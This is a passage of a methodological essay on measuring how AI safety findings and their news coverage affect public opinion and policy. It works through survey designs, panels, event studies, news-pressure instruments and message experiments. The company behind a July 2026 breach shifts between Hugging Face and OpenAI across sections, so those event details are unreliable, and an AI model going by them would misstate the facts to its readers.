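Stecher dropped the province where the attack happened, kept only the ethnic groups with at least ten respondents on each side of the date, and adjusted for characteristics that predicted support. The estimated fall grew to 7.0 points (p = 0.07). A placebo test applied the same adjustments to the interviews from before the attack, as if an event had happened between 29 and 30 March. It found a rise of 9.7 points (p = 0.01), which was larger than the estimated fall after the real attack. A second placebo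 date, after the attack, gave a difference of only 0.4 points, but that test had just 268 people.

Narrowing the window can make this problem worse, because interviews from neighbouring days may come from different places. Matching people by location didn't work either, because for half of those who answered before the attack, the nearest person who answered afterwards was more than about 19 kilometres away. Stecher concludes that the design usually deserves no more trust than other comparisons that adjust for observed differences. The design's advantage is that researchers can see the order of the interviews and test other dates.

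The placebo tests suggest that the problem extends well beyond Kenya, so it may also affect American polls about AI, even though most take place online or by phone and don't have travelling interviewers. *Type I Error Inflation in Unexpected Event During Survey Designs*, a preprint, reports more than 45 million placebo tests on surveys from 40 countries between 2002 and 2024. Standard methods produced statistically significant effects at more than twice the expected 5% rate, mostly because the mix of respondents changed during fieldwork or because opinion was already moving.

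The preprint proposes adjusting the test to the false-positive rate of the particular setting. If 12% of a survey's placebo dates give a p-value below 0.05, the researcher would require a lower p-value for the real date, one that only 5% of the placebo dates reach. This makes false positives rarer, but it doesn't remove bias from the estimate. In the Garissa study, a stricter test would leave the estimated fall at 7.0 points, and researchers still couldn't tell how much of it was due to the attack.

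### When the news changes who answers

An event can also affect who agrees to take a survey, and this can happen even if the pollster contacts people in a perfectly random order. Suppose 40% of adults are worried about AI, and 5% of all adults agree to be interviewed. A laboratory then publishes an alarming finding. It changes nobody's mind, but worried people become keener to talk about AI, and 6% of them now agree. The worried share of the sample becomes

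(0.40 × 6) / (0.40 × 6 + 0.60 × 5) = 44%.

The poll shows a false rise of more than 4 points, which is larger than many real effects are likely to be. A change in who responds could also make it look as if the finding had reduced concern, if the news made worried people avoid the subject. Weighting by age, sex and education won't correct either error, because two people of the same age, sex and education may differ in how much they worry.

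Müller's *Assessing Sample Imbalances in Event-Study Designs* proposes a way to judge how much unobserved differences between people interviewed before and after an event could affect the result. The researcher adjusts for observed differences, then calculates how strongly an unobserved one would need to influence both participation and answers to overturn the result. If it would need to be much stronger than, say, the influence of age, the result is fairly safe. Müller applied the method to the Charlie Hebdo attack and to 14 published studies of terrorist attacks, and found that some of their results were less robust than they had seemed. The method doesn't show whether such an unobserved difference exists, so the researcher still has to judge how plausible it is.

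People may also answer less honestly after an event. *Analyzing the impact of events through surveys* (Bertoli, Jakli and Pascoe, 2026) treats this as a separate source of bias, alongside differences between respondents, changes over time and anticipation. After a widely reported AI break-in, for example, some respondents might feel they should sound concerned.

Pollsters can prevent some of these problems by planning ahead. They might use quotas, which fix how many people of each type a survey must include, to make the groups alike, but Bertoli and colleagues show that quotas can increase bias under some conditions. A rolling cross-section, in which the pollster starts contacting a new random group each day, is better, but the interview date still isn't fully random because people who refuse at first tend to answer later. In the rolling survey for Canada's 2015 election, each refusal was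 associated with an interview almost seven days later.

For anticipated events, Bertoli and colleagues recommend stating the counterfactual explicitly. For example, a survey might have been in the field on 26 August, when the promised reports on the Hugging Face breach came out. If the counterfactual is that the reports were delayed at the last minute, the survey would measure what the reports themselves added, since people would have expected them either way. If the counterfactual is that nobody had promised a report, the anticipation problem returns.

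### The Annenberg survey in July 2026

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents a survey that was under way when Hugging Face first disclosed its breach on 16 July. The center interviewed 1,320 American adults online in two groups, 652 from 16 to 28 June and 668 from 7 to 19 July. Few people outside the company can have expected the news, so the survey seems a good candidate for the design.

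The report gives only the first and last day of each group's interviews. If the July interviews were evenly spread over the 13 days, about 462 people answered before the disclosure and 206 on the day or afterwards. Take the question of whether government has done too little to regulate AI, to which 68% of the whole sample said yes. The standard error of the difference between the two periods would be

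√[0.68 × 0.32 × (1/462 + 1/206)] = 0.039,

or 3.9 points, which gives a margin of error of about ±8 points. The July group had a design effect of 1.66, and this widens the margin to ±10. By the power calculation used earlier for pairs of polls, the disclosure would have had to shift opinion by about 14 points for the survey to detect it reliably.

Even these figures are probably optimistic. Online panel members often answer soon after an invitation, so the later group may have been smaller. With only 100 people in it, the margin would be about ±13 points. Leaving out everyone who answered on 16 July, as the French study did with the day of the attack, would also shrink the later group.

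Few respondents can have heard the news by then, either, because the last interview took place two days before OpenAI's admission. We can generously assume that a fifth of the later group had heard, and that all of those who didn't already think government had done too little changed their minds. The share holding that view would then rise by 0.20 × 32, or 6.4 points, which is still inside the margin of error. A researcher who found no difference would therefore learn almost nothing about the disclosure's effect.

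The June group would at least allow a placebo test. Comparing it with the people who answered from 7 to 15 July would show whether opinion differed between two periods before the disclosure, although the margin of error would still be about ±7 points.

The July survey came closer to being useful than most polls do. A pollster who interviews for four days each month is interviewing only about 13% of the time, so most findings will come out between polls. A longer fieldwork period covers more events, but it spreads the interviews over more days and increases the differences between early and late respondents. Muñoz and colleagues therefore prefer short surveys when an event does fall within one.

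### What a panel adds

The same survey is more informative as a panel, because 1,241 of the 1,320 people who answered in the summer had also answered between 17 February and 20 March. The Annenberg Public Policy Center could therefore measure how each of those 1,241 people's views had changed.

To see why this helps, let σ be the standard deviation of the answers in each wave and n the number of people. If the pollster draws a new sample each time, the variance of the change in the average is 2σ²/n, because each wave contributes its own sampling error. If the same people answer twice, it is

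2σ²(1 − ρ)/n,

where ρ is the correlation between a person's first and second answers. A sample that happens to contain too many opponents of data centers in spring will contain most of the same opponents in summer. Subtracting one wave from the other cancels much of that error. If answers in the two waves were unrelated, ρ would be 0 and the panel would bring no gain. If ρ were 0.5, it would halve the variance.

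Surveying the same people twice gave a more precise estimate of the rise in opposition to local data centers, from 48.9% to 60.6%. Treating the two waves as separate samples gives a rise of 11.8 points, with a 95% interval from +6.9 to +16.6. Measuring each person's change among those who answered both waves gives 12.5 points, with an interval from +9.0 to +16.1. The narrower interval implies a ρ of about 0.5. To get the same precision from new samples, the center would have needed about 2,500 people in each wave, nearly twice as many as it had.

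The share who said government had done too little to regulate AI rose by only 2.5 points, with an interval from −2.1 to +7.2. The panel estimate is 3.4 points, with an interval from −0.3 to +7.1. Both intervals include zero. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country fell slightly, by an amount chance could easily explain. So people didn't become clearly more alarmed about AI in general. Opposition to data centers rose by 12 points, and a researcher who used it as a measure of alarm could have credited that rise to almost any safety finding published that spring.

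On the regulation question, the panel could reliably detect only changes of about 5 points or more, compared with 6 to 7 points for separate samples. Detecting a 2-point change would take about 8,700 people who answered twice. The precision gained by surveying the same people twice is more valuable when researchers can't simply recruit more people, as with legislators and their staff.

A panel can also strengthen the unexpected-event design. *The Longitudinal Unexpected Event during Survey Design* (Bargsted 2025) combines the two and applies them to Chile's 2022 constitutional referendum. The researcher can measure how much each respondent has changed since the previous wave, then compare those who answered after the event with those who answered before it. This difference-in-differences comparison removes any fixed difference between early and late respondents. Further waves can show how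 long an effect lasts.

Measuring each person's change doesn't necessarily make the estimate more precise. The variance of one person's change is 2σ²(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between their two answers. This is smaller than the variance of a single answer, σ², only if ρ is above 0.5. For Annenberg's regulation question, the intervals imply a ρ of about 0.4, so subtracting the spring answers would widen the July margin from ±10 to about ±11. Using the spring answer as a control variable in a regression reduces the variance to σ²(1 − ρ²) and the margin to about ±9, which is still far too wide to detect the effect of the July disclosure.

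Panels also lose people, and a panel that loses mostly the worried or mostly the unworried would be biased. Annenberg kept 93% of its spring respondents, which is high. Answering the questions once may also affect how people answer them again. If they repeat their spring answers to be consistent, a real change will look smaller than it is. To address this, Bertoli and colleagues propose the dual randomized survey, a modified panel that borrows from the rolling cross-section. But researchers have to set it up before the event, so it suits a report with a scheduled publication date better than a disclosure like Hugging Face's.

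## How can the effect of news coverage be separated from that of the finding?

A survey that happens to be under way when a finding comes out can show whether people's answers changed afterward, but not how much of the change was due to the publicity. Comparing famous findings with obscure ones doesn't show that either, because more serious findings tend to get both more news coverage and more hearings.

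To isolate the publicity effect, researchers need a good measure of coverage, and they need coverage to vary for reasons unrelated to the finding.

### Measuring coverage

The usual measure of news coverage is the number of articles per day or week that match a list of search terms. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos encountered most of the difficulties with this method in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a study of which AI risks the press covers in six countries. They searched GDELT, a free database of global online news, for 40 terms. They took 31 from New York Times articles on AI and nine from articles linked to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of AI failures. The search returned 921,057 links from January 2022 to October 2024. They kept the 178,172 links from a curated list of outlets, which excluded aggregators and press-release sites. They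 could read only 31,252 of those articles, because the rest had disappeared or required payment or registration.

A study of laboratories' findings should exclude press-release sites from its news sample, since companies can fill those sites with their own announcements. Paywalls are a harder problem. If congressional staff mostly read paywalled outlets, a sample of free articles will miss the coverage most likely to reach legislators.

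Search terms can return irrelevant articles and miss relevant ones. A search for "Hugging Face" returns business news about the company, while an article about the July breach may never name the report it is based on. Researchers therefore often use a language model to sort the articles. Allaham and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label each article by whether it described an effect of AI. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), a version of the project covering more countries, reports a macro-averaged recall of 0.83 on 300 hand-checked labels. This is the average of the model's success rates on articles that described an effect and on articles that didn't. If those rates stay constant, the measured change in the share of articles describing an effect is 2 × 0.83 − 1, or 66%, of the true change, so a real rise of 10 percentage points would be measured as 6.6.

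News agencies such as Reuters sell the same story to many outlets, so one reporter's article can look like many separate reports. A study of how many people could have read about the finding should count the copies, but a study of how many journalists looked into it should count the story once.

Raw counts also rise when the database adds outlets. Suppose it collects 50,000 articles a day in June, 500 of them about AI safety, and 80,000 a day in September, 800 of them on that topic. The count has risen by 60%, but the share is still 1%. The share corrects for the database's growth, but it falls when a war increases other coverage, even if the finding gets as many stories as before. Researchers should therefore report both the count and the share.

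### Leads and lags

Once they have a measure of coverage, researchers can examine how it and the policy outcome change around the date of a finding. The interrupted time series fits a straight line on each side of the date. An event study estimates each period separately. Suppose a researcher follows several topics, such as AI hacking and AI deception, and each has a finding published in a different week. The regression is

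Yᵢₜ = aᵢ + gₜ + Σ bₖ·Dᵏᵢₜ + error, summing over every k except −1.

- Yᵢₜ is the outcome for topic i in week t, such as the number of members of Congress who mention it.
- aᵢ is the topic's usual level.
- gₜ captures whatever affects all the topics in week t, such as an election.
- Dᵏᵢₜ is 1 if week t is k weeks after topic i's finding, and 0 otherwise. Negative values of k are weeks before it.
- bₖ is the estimated effect k weeks after the finding, relative to the week just before it.

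The leads are the estimates for the weeks before the finding, and the lags are those for the weeks after. If the topics would have moved in parallel without the findings, and nobody saw the findings coming, the leads should all be near zero. Leads that slope upwards suggest that the topic was already gaining attention, which would make the other topics a poor counterfactual. They can also mean that people anticipated the finding, as many in Washington did before the August reports on the Hugging Face breach.

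Flat leads are necessary for a convincing estimate but not sufficient, partly because leads are noisy. Suppose a pollster has only one series of weekly polls, each of 1,250 people, and so can't use other topics to remove a trend. Concern about AI is rising by 1 point a week, and the finding has no effect. The expected leads are −3, −2 and −1 for the fourth, third and second weeks before the finding. Each has a margin of error of about ±3.9, so they will usually look flat. Five weeks after the finding, the expected estimate is +6, well outside the margin. A line fitted through the four polls before the finding would detect the trend only about a third of the time.

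Leads also can't detect a cause that arrives in the same week as the finding. If a laboratory holds back a result until a committee is ready to act, the leads may be flat, but the lags will still include the effect of the committee's existing plans.

A researcher can estimate the regression twice, first with news coverage as the outcome and then with policy. If policy changes after findings that got no coverage, officials probably learned of them in some other way, such as a private briefing. If policy changes only after heavily covered findings, publicity may be the reason, or the press may have picked out the serious findings.

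### Self-driving cars before and after

Abraham, Chen and colleagues used a simpler before-and-after comparison in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). They did not measure opinion or policy, but the number of incidents in the AI Incident Database, which relies mostly on news reports. For each of 17 events in the history of self-driving cars, including three fatal crashes and eight regulatory actions, they used a t-test to compare the average monthly number of incidents in the six months before and the six months after. They raised the p-values to allow for the number of tests, because 17 tests at the 5% level would give about one false positive even if no event had any effect. None of the 17 changes was statistically significant.

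Abraham and colleagues had predicted whether each event would raise or lower the count. The count moved as predicted after six events, moved the opposite way after eight, and barely changed after three. They argue that the results are mixed because companies respond quickly. Uber, for example, stopped testing within nine days of a fatal crash in March 2018, so the months after the crash include both the shock and the response. But with six months on each side of an event, a t-test can reliably detect only a change of about 1.8 standard deviations, even before the correction. By my arithmetic, that is roughly 1.6 incidents a month, in a series that averaged 0.6. The result would therefore be expected whether or not the events mattered.

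The Uber case also shows how bundling prevents separate estimates. The crash and the suspension both happened in March 2018, and the data are monthly, so both estimates come from the same comparison and show the same fall of 0.68 standard deviations.

The most useful case for a study of publicity is Cruise, a robotaxi company that suspended operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The media-based incident count rose by 0.37 standard deviations in the following six months, which the researchers attribute to a spike in coverage. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision, and Cruise's reports fell from 6–8 a month to near zero because its cars were off the road. The two series aren't directly comparable, since the media-based count includes other companies. But the correlation between media-based incidents and all companies'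 official reports was also only 0.12 from 2019 to 2025.

To compare the effects of more and less coverage, a researcher has to hold the underlying danger constant. A count of incidents taken from the news can't serve as the control, because it partly measures coverage. A better control would come from a source that doesn't depend on journalists, such as mandatory reports to a regulator or a laboratory's review of all its test runs.

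The same researchers' work on deepfakes shows why leads are worth estimating. They grouped laws and platform policies into four waves and compared the six months before each wave with the six months after. Reported deepfake risk rose by about one standard deviation after each of the first two waves, and both rises were statistically significant. The researchers' explanation is that risk was already rising, which leads would have helped to show. Without leads, the results could be read as evidence that the early laws made deepfakes worse.

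They place more weight on a policy that TikTok adopted in August 2020, after which risk fell by 1.78 standard deviations. There is also reason to doubt this evidence, because their more detailed breakdown of the series dates the start of a low period to July, before the policy, and the database was then recording only one deepfake incident every three to five months.

### Does one AI story crowd out another?

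Coverage of one finding may displace other AI news, so part of its effect on policy could be to draw attention away from other issues. In 2023, critics argued that warnings about extinction risk that spring, including an open letter calling for a pause in AI development and a statement signed by the heads of leading laboratories, were distracting the public and legislators from present harms such as algorithmic bias.

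Late that year, someone working in AI governance tested the claim using five kinds of evidence:

- **Policy.** President Biden's executive order on AI in October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. On the other side, three of the four roundtables about risks at the UK's AI Safety Summit concerned subjects related to extinction risk.
- **Google searches.** Interest in 11 of 14 topics, people and organizations associated with present harms was higher after the spring than before it.
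- **Followers.** Well-known critics of present harms gained followers on Twitter at least as fast as before.
- **Funding.** The Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, in August.
- **Environmentalism.** Concern about climate change doesn't appear to have stopped people from caring about air pollution, though the analyst was unsure about this comparison.

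The analyst concluded that the warnings had probably not reduced attention to present harms so far, and called each piece of evidence weak.

Rising trends are hard to interpret because interest in AI as a whole was rising after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Interest in algorithmic bias rose by 0.5 standard deviations, but it might have risen by 0.8 without the warnings. A topic can also gain searches while losing its share of attention, and the share may be what matters when a committee has time for only one hearing.

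The analysis also included a regression that adjusted for general interest in AI. Ten of the 14 estimates were indistinguishable from zero. Interest in extinction risk was associated with less interest in copyright (−0.3 standard deviations) and "AI ethics" (−0.1), but with more interest in the Algorithmic Justice League (+0.3) and the linguist Emily Bender (+0.4), a prominent critic of the industry. This looks more like a mixture of small effects than general displacement.

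But the regression assumes that general interest in AI affects interest in extinction risk and not the other way round. If the warnings made people more curious about AI, and some of them then read about bias, the adjustment removes part of the warnings' effect. It also assumes that nothing else influenced both kinds of interest. The analyst acknowledged that the model was inaccurate and probably left out confounders.

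### When politicians cause the coverage

Journalists write about what politicians are doing, so political interest in a finding can produce coverage of it. A researcher who finds that coverage and policy activity rise together may therefore wrongly conclude that the coverage caused the policy. Eisensee and Strömberg give an example from foreign policy in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007). Influential politicians had spoken about the crisis in Somalia before television covered it, though people often cite the American intervention there in 1992 as a case of television driving policy.

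A small model shows how large the resulting error can be. Suppose each extra article about a finding leads to 0.1 more speeches in Congress, and each speech leads to 2 more articles. Other causes make weekly speeches vary with a standard deviation of 2 and weekly articles with a standard deviation of 5. (These numbers are invented.) A regression of speeches on articles then gives

(0.1 × 5² + 2 × 2²) / (5² + 2² × 2²) = 10.5 / 41 ≈ 0.26,

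which is more than two and a half times the true effect of 0.1. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the error isn't due to chance.

House members and attorneys general sent letters on 3 August 2026, and the press covered them. Articles about the letters also described the OpenAI breach, so a count of August articles about the breach partly measures the political response. A researcher could count only articles from 21 July to 2 August, or exclude those that mention a legislator. Either would help, but neither would exclude articles that began with a call from a senator's office to a reporter. Comparing the dates of articles and speeches has the same limitation, because it shows only who acted first in public.

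### Publishing on random dates

Randomizing when a story appears ensures that its timing doesn't depend on how serious the subject is or how interested politicians are in it. In *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (2017), King, Schneer and White recruited 48 mostly small American news outlets for such an experiment. Groups of outlets wrote and published articles on subjects the researchers had approved, on dates the researchers chose at random. The outcome was the number of Twitter posts about the broad policy area, such as jobs or immigration.

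The articles led to 13,166 additional posts over the following week, an increase of 62.7% "relative to a day's volume". That percentage compares a week's extra posts with a single ordinary day's total. An ordinary day must have had about 21,000 posts, so the week's total rose by about 9%, which is still a large effect for a few articles. According to Harvard Gazette, three outlets were enough to produce it, and the articles could also shift the balance of opinion by several percentage points.

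Randomizing publication dates rather than readers deals with a problem that King (2019) called spillover. A single story may reach everyone in the country, leaving no unexposed group for comparison. The experiment instead compares the same country at different times. The drawback is that the sample size is the number of publication dates, no matter how many people post.

The study is weaker evidence about policy, because Twitter users aren't a random sample of voters and posting about an issue isn't the same as voting or passing a bill. The effect may also be different at larger outlets. *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (2025), which King later wrote with Anand and others, describes four experiments with a major outlet.

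An experiment like this with AI findings would estimate the effect of publicity directly. A researcher would collect findings that are already public but have had little coverage, pick two similar weeks for each, and toss a coin to choose the week in which a group of outlets writes about it. The finding is public in both weeks, so only the coverage changes. If wide coverage moves the outcome by half the standard deviation of the usual difference between two such weeks, the experiment would need about 32 findings to detect the effect reliably. At least that many obscure AI safety papers appear each year.

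Finding willing outlets would be harder. Letting researchers choose what journalists cover and when they publish violated any reputable outlet's code of ethics, according to Harvard Magazine's *How news outlets have the power to change conversation*. King's team approached the outlets in 2011 and published its results six years later. Editors would be even less willing to delay breaking news, so the method suits background articles on older findings and would be of little use for studying a disclosure like OpenAI's in July.

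Laboratories and government institutes could randomize their own publicity with less difficulty. Two versions are possible:

- **Random release dates.** A laboratory finishes a report and draws its publication date at random from the next eight weeks. Comparing weeks just after release with weeks in which a finished report was still waiting estimates the effect of publishing now instead of a little later. The laboratory couldn't brief officials in the meantime, because that would give them the finding early.
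- **Random promotion.** The laboratory publishes everything on schedule, but chance decides which reports get a press release, a blog post and interviews. This comes closer to the publicity effect, though the contrast may be small if journalists ignore most press releases anyway.

Random release dates are acceptable only for routine results, such as periodic test scores, because nobody should delay a report of a break-in or a serious flaw for an experiment. Random promotion is easier to defend because it withholds nothing from the public. But it requires a company to give up control over which of its findings get attention, and a company lobbying for a particular bill may not want to do that.

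### When other news crowds a finding out

Researchers can also use unplanned variation in coverage. In May 1999 a storm in India killed 278 people on the day that a student shot six classmates at a high school near Atlanta. The American television networks covered the shooting and not the storm, and the storm's victims received no relief from the US government. A similar storm about a year earlier struck when there was less other news. The networks covered it, and its victims received relief.

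Eisensee and Strömberg studied this pattern in 5,212 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. The networks covered about 10% of them, and the Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance, which provides emergency aid, responded to 19%. Eisensee and Strömberg measured competing news by whether the Olympic Games took place just after the disaster and by "news pressure", the number of minutes that evening broadcasts gave to their top three stories, averaged over the 40 days after the disaster.

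When news pressure was 2.4 minutes (two standard deviations) higher, a disaster's chance of coverage was 4 percentage points lower and its chance of relief was 3 points lower. Competing news is the instrument here. An instrument is something that changes coverage and affects the outcome only through coverage. If that holds, the 4-point drop in the chance of coverage caused the 3-point drop in the chance of relief, so coverage raised the chance of relief by 3/4, or 75 points. A disaster during the Olympics was about 5 points less likely to be in the news and 6 points less likely to receive relief, which by the same arithmetic implies an effect of 120 points.

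Their formal estimates, which include adjustments for country, year, month and type of disaster, are close to those ratios:

| Method | Effect of coverage on the chance of relief |
|---|---|
| Covered disasters compared with uncovered ones | 29 points |
| The same, also adjusted for numbers killed and affected | 13–16 points |
| News pressure as the only instrument | 74 points |
| Olympics as the only instrument | 110 points |
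| Both instruments | 68 points |

An effect on a probability cannot exceed 100 points, so the Olympics figure mainly shows how imprecise the method is. The standard error of the combined estimate is 25 points, which puts the 95% interval at roughly 19 to 117 points.

The instrument estimates are larger than the simple comparisons because the two methods measure the effect for different disasters. An enormous earthquake gets coverage and relief regardless of competing news, and a minor flood gets neither. Competing news affects coverage only of disasters that are borderline newsworthy, and those are often borderline cases for relief too. Eisensee and Strömberg put the average effect over all disasters at no more than about 16 percentage points.

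The estimate depends on the assumption that competing news affects relief only through coverage. That would be false if a big story also kept officials too busy to think about a distant flood. To test this, Eisensee and Strömberg dropped the 1968, 1972, 1980 and 1984 Olympics, which had caused political disputes, and the relationship with relief was as strong as before. The World Series, which is hardly political, had an effect of similar size, though it wasn't statistically significant. They also dropped the third of disasters with the highest news pressure each year, reasoning that a slow news week doesn't give officials a reason to send aid. The estimates stayed the same or grew. These checks don't prove the assumption, but distraction would have to affect officials in an unusual way to produce all these results.

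The assumption that competing news affects policy only by reducing coverage is much less plausible for AI policy than for disaster relief. An ambassador could declare a disaster and release up to $25,000 without asking Congress. An AI bill needs committee time, floor time and votes, and a war or a budget crisis takes those away even if it doesn't reduce coverage of AI. Sporting events are therefore safer instruments than political news. A researcher could also test the assumption on legislative work on AI that the press almost never covers, such as technical amendments to research programmes. If that work slows down in heavy news weeks, competing news is affecting legislators directly and the instrument is invalid.

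Another difficulty is that companies choose when to publish their findings, whereas nobody chooses the date of an earthquake. A company can publish an embarrassing result during the Olympics and hold a result it wants noticed until they end, so findings published in busy news weeks may differ from the rest. One remedy is to use only competing news that nobody could have foreseen when the laboratory fixed the publication date, such as the Atlanta shooting.

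Even with a valid instrument, there are too few AI findings to estimate the effect of coverage precisely. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so using 200 findings instead of 5,212 disasters would raise it from 25 points to about 130. The instrument would also be very weak. Statisticians usually want an F-statistic above 10 as evidence that an instrument changes coverage, and Eisensee and Strömberg's was typically a little above that. With 200 findings it would be close to 1, the value expected when an instrument has no effect on coverage.

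A study could reach several thousand findings by including every AI safety paper and checking, for example, whether any congressional document cites each one. But most of those papers would get no news coverage whatever week they came out, so competing stories would have little coverage to displace.

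## What do experiments that show people real findings establish?

There are too few AI safety findings to compare publicized and obscure ones precisely, but plenty of people could read about one. A survey experiment randomly assigns some respondents to read about a finding before they answer, while the rest read something else or nothing.

Suppose a pollster interviews 3,000 adults. A randomly chosen half read a short summary of a finding, and the other half read an article about gardening. Everyone then says whether AI companies should have to test their models. If 45% of the first half and 40% of the second say yes, the estimated effect is 5 points. The background trend, earlier news and the pollster's house effect can't explain the difference, because they affect both halves equally. The two halves differ only by chance and by what they read. About 1,500 people per group are enough to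 detect a 5-point effect reliably.

### What random assignment leaves out

The 5-point effect of reading about the finding is an average that includes people who would never have read about it at home. An experiment can separate the effect on people who would choose to read about it by adding a group whose members choose between the two articles. Suppose a quarter of that group choose the finding, and 42% of the whole group support testing, compared with 40% of the control group. The 2-point difference must come from the quarter who read about the finding, so the effect on them was 2/0.25, or 8 points. For the average over everyone to be 5 points, reading about the finding must raise support among the others by (5 − 2)/0.75, or 4 points.

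The 2-point estimate is a better guide than the 5-point one to what happens when a finding appears among other news, though even a choice between two articles gives a finding more attention than most get. The 8-point estimate for those who chose to read is imprecise, with a margin of error of about ±14 points if each group had 1,500 people.

Most experiments also show people one message at a time. Outside the experiment, readers may see the company's reply or a sceptical expert's comments in the same article, and these could cancel much of the finding's effect. Researchers can test this by adding a group that reads the finding and the reply together.

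Finally, respondents usually answer within minutes of reading, while a bill takes months to reach a vote.

### Experiments with warnings and stories

Few experiments, if any, have shown the public an actual AI safety finding. Most use warnings, general narratives about AI or accounts of incidents.

The largest set of experiments tested the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments with a total of 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and the third had 4,800 Americans in June. Participants were randomly assigned to see five headlines about catastrophic risk, five about immediate harms such as bias, five about AI's benefits, or none. The headlines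 came with short opening texts, all rewritten by ChatGPT from real ones in the style of the New York Times so that the writing would not differ between groups.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how large their impact would be. The table gives the effects of the catastrophic-risk headlines compared with no headlines. The p-values in brackets are adjusted for the number of tests because the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses.

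| Belief (scale) | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (0.00) | | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI can cause existential harm (1–10) | | | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 (0.00) | | +0.12 (0.22) |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1–10) | | | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Immediate harm is likely (1–10) | | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Immediate harm would have a large impact (1–10) | | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

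The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a step on a five-point scale. Answers on such scales typically have a standard deviation of about 1.2, so the effect is roughly a fifth of a standard deviation, equivalent to a shift of roughly 10 percentage points on a yes-or-no question that splits opinion evenly.

The last row concerns whether extinction headlines distract people from immediate harms. In May, the headlines lowered the perceived impact of those harms by 0.42 points, as critics of extinction warnings would predict. The June experiment didn't reproduce this. From its unadjusted p-value of 0.45, I calculate a 95% interval of about −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall as large as May's. So if extinction headlines reduce concern about present harms, the reduction is probably small.

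That conclusion applies to concern, but the critics were also worried about attention. Rankings come closer to measuring attention than ratings do, because they force people to choose. Hoes and Gilardi included rankings in their earlier experiments but dropped them from the last one.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) made people choose between messages to find out which would mobilize the public. It surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, using 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent answered 15 questions, and each question showed four messages chosen at random and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about jobs did best, messages about children also did well, and messages about existential risk came last overall.

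This method, called maximum difference scaling, shows which messages people prefer. It has no control group, so it can't show whether any message changes a reader's mind. If all 18 messages had made people less willing to sign a petition, one of them would still have ranked first. The result is also compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's, since a headline can make people believe that AI is capable of catastrophe without making them want to do anything about it.

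Stories about individual victims raised more concern than statistics in an experiment that Tabi Ward led for her honours thesis. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* reports that 1,794 people in the US, the UK and Australia each read one story about a risk such as deepfakes, harmful chatbots or biased facial recognition. One version of each story followed a single victim, and the other gave statistics about the scale of the problem. Concern rose after every story, including those with statistics. Most of the stories came from news reports, but the most compelling one, about a nerve agent designed by AI, was invented.

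If stories also cause more alarm than numbers when people read about safety findings, most findings are at a disadvantage, because a finding is usually a number. Journalists could report Anthropic's review of its test runs as a story about the hacked organizations or as a rate, and Ward's result suggests that the story would cause more alarm.

Experts might respond differently from the public, but the evidence on them is thin. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, about 10% of those he had contacted. They rated nine statements about AI, read a passage, and rated the statements again. Chance assigned them one of four passages:

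- an excerpt by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the difficulty of making AI systems pursue human goals;
- Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which mostly concerns other technologies;
- part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid scenario of the near future;
- a WIRED article about a new way to block malicious uses of AI, which served as the baseline.

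Concern rose slightly after the readings, but none of the passages had a statistically significant effect. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per passage. Even if each person's first answer predicted the second well (a correlation of 0.7), a study with groups that small could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more. That is about 0.7 points on Field's five-point scale, nearly three times the effect that Hoes and Gilardi found in the public. Field suggests that experts resist changing their views. That may be true, but a study of this size would probably have found no significant effect even if experts were as persuadable as the public.

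The WIRED article is also a problem as a baseline. It is about a safety method, so it is the closest of the four passages to a safety finding. If it reassured readers, the other passages would look more alarming compared with it than they are.

### Experiments with published findings

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) used published findings about energy, not safety, in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. Their 2,142 American respondents read one of two texts or none. The negative text reported an estimate that putting AI into every Google search would use 29.2 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, as much as Ireland. The positive text reported that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050. Half the readers of each text were told the source was a scientist or scientific study, and half that it was a news article.

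All outcomes were measured on scales from −100 to +100. The negative text lowered people's belief that AI is good for the environment by 29 points, and the positive text raised it by 21. Effects on policy views were much smaller. The negative text raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by 5.4 points, and the positive text lowered it by 4.2. Brodeur and colleagues had predicted the direction of these effects, so they used one-sided tests, which gave p-values of 0.027 and 0.069, implying a standard error of about 2.8 points. The two-sided 95% interval for the negative text therefore runs from about 0 to 11, and the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 8 points or more.

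A reader who became much more pessimistic about AI and the environment became only slightly more favourable to regulating AI, with pessimism changing about five times as much as support for regulation. If safety findings work the same way, the 10-point change in belief from Hoes and Gilardi's headlines would correspond to perhaps 2 points of support for a rule, which only a very large experiment could detect. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different scales and subjects.

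The attributed source of the information made almost no difference. Apart from the attribution, the two versions of each text were nearly identical, so the experiment doesn't show that press coverage is as persuasive as the original research. A real newspaper article would also have its own headline, its own quotations and probably some mistakes.

### Two studies without random assignment

Some of the most striking results on AI risk come from studies in which everybody got the same message.

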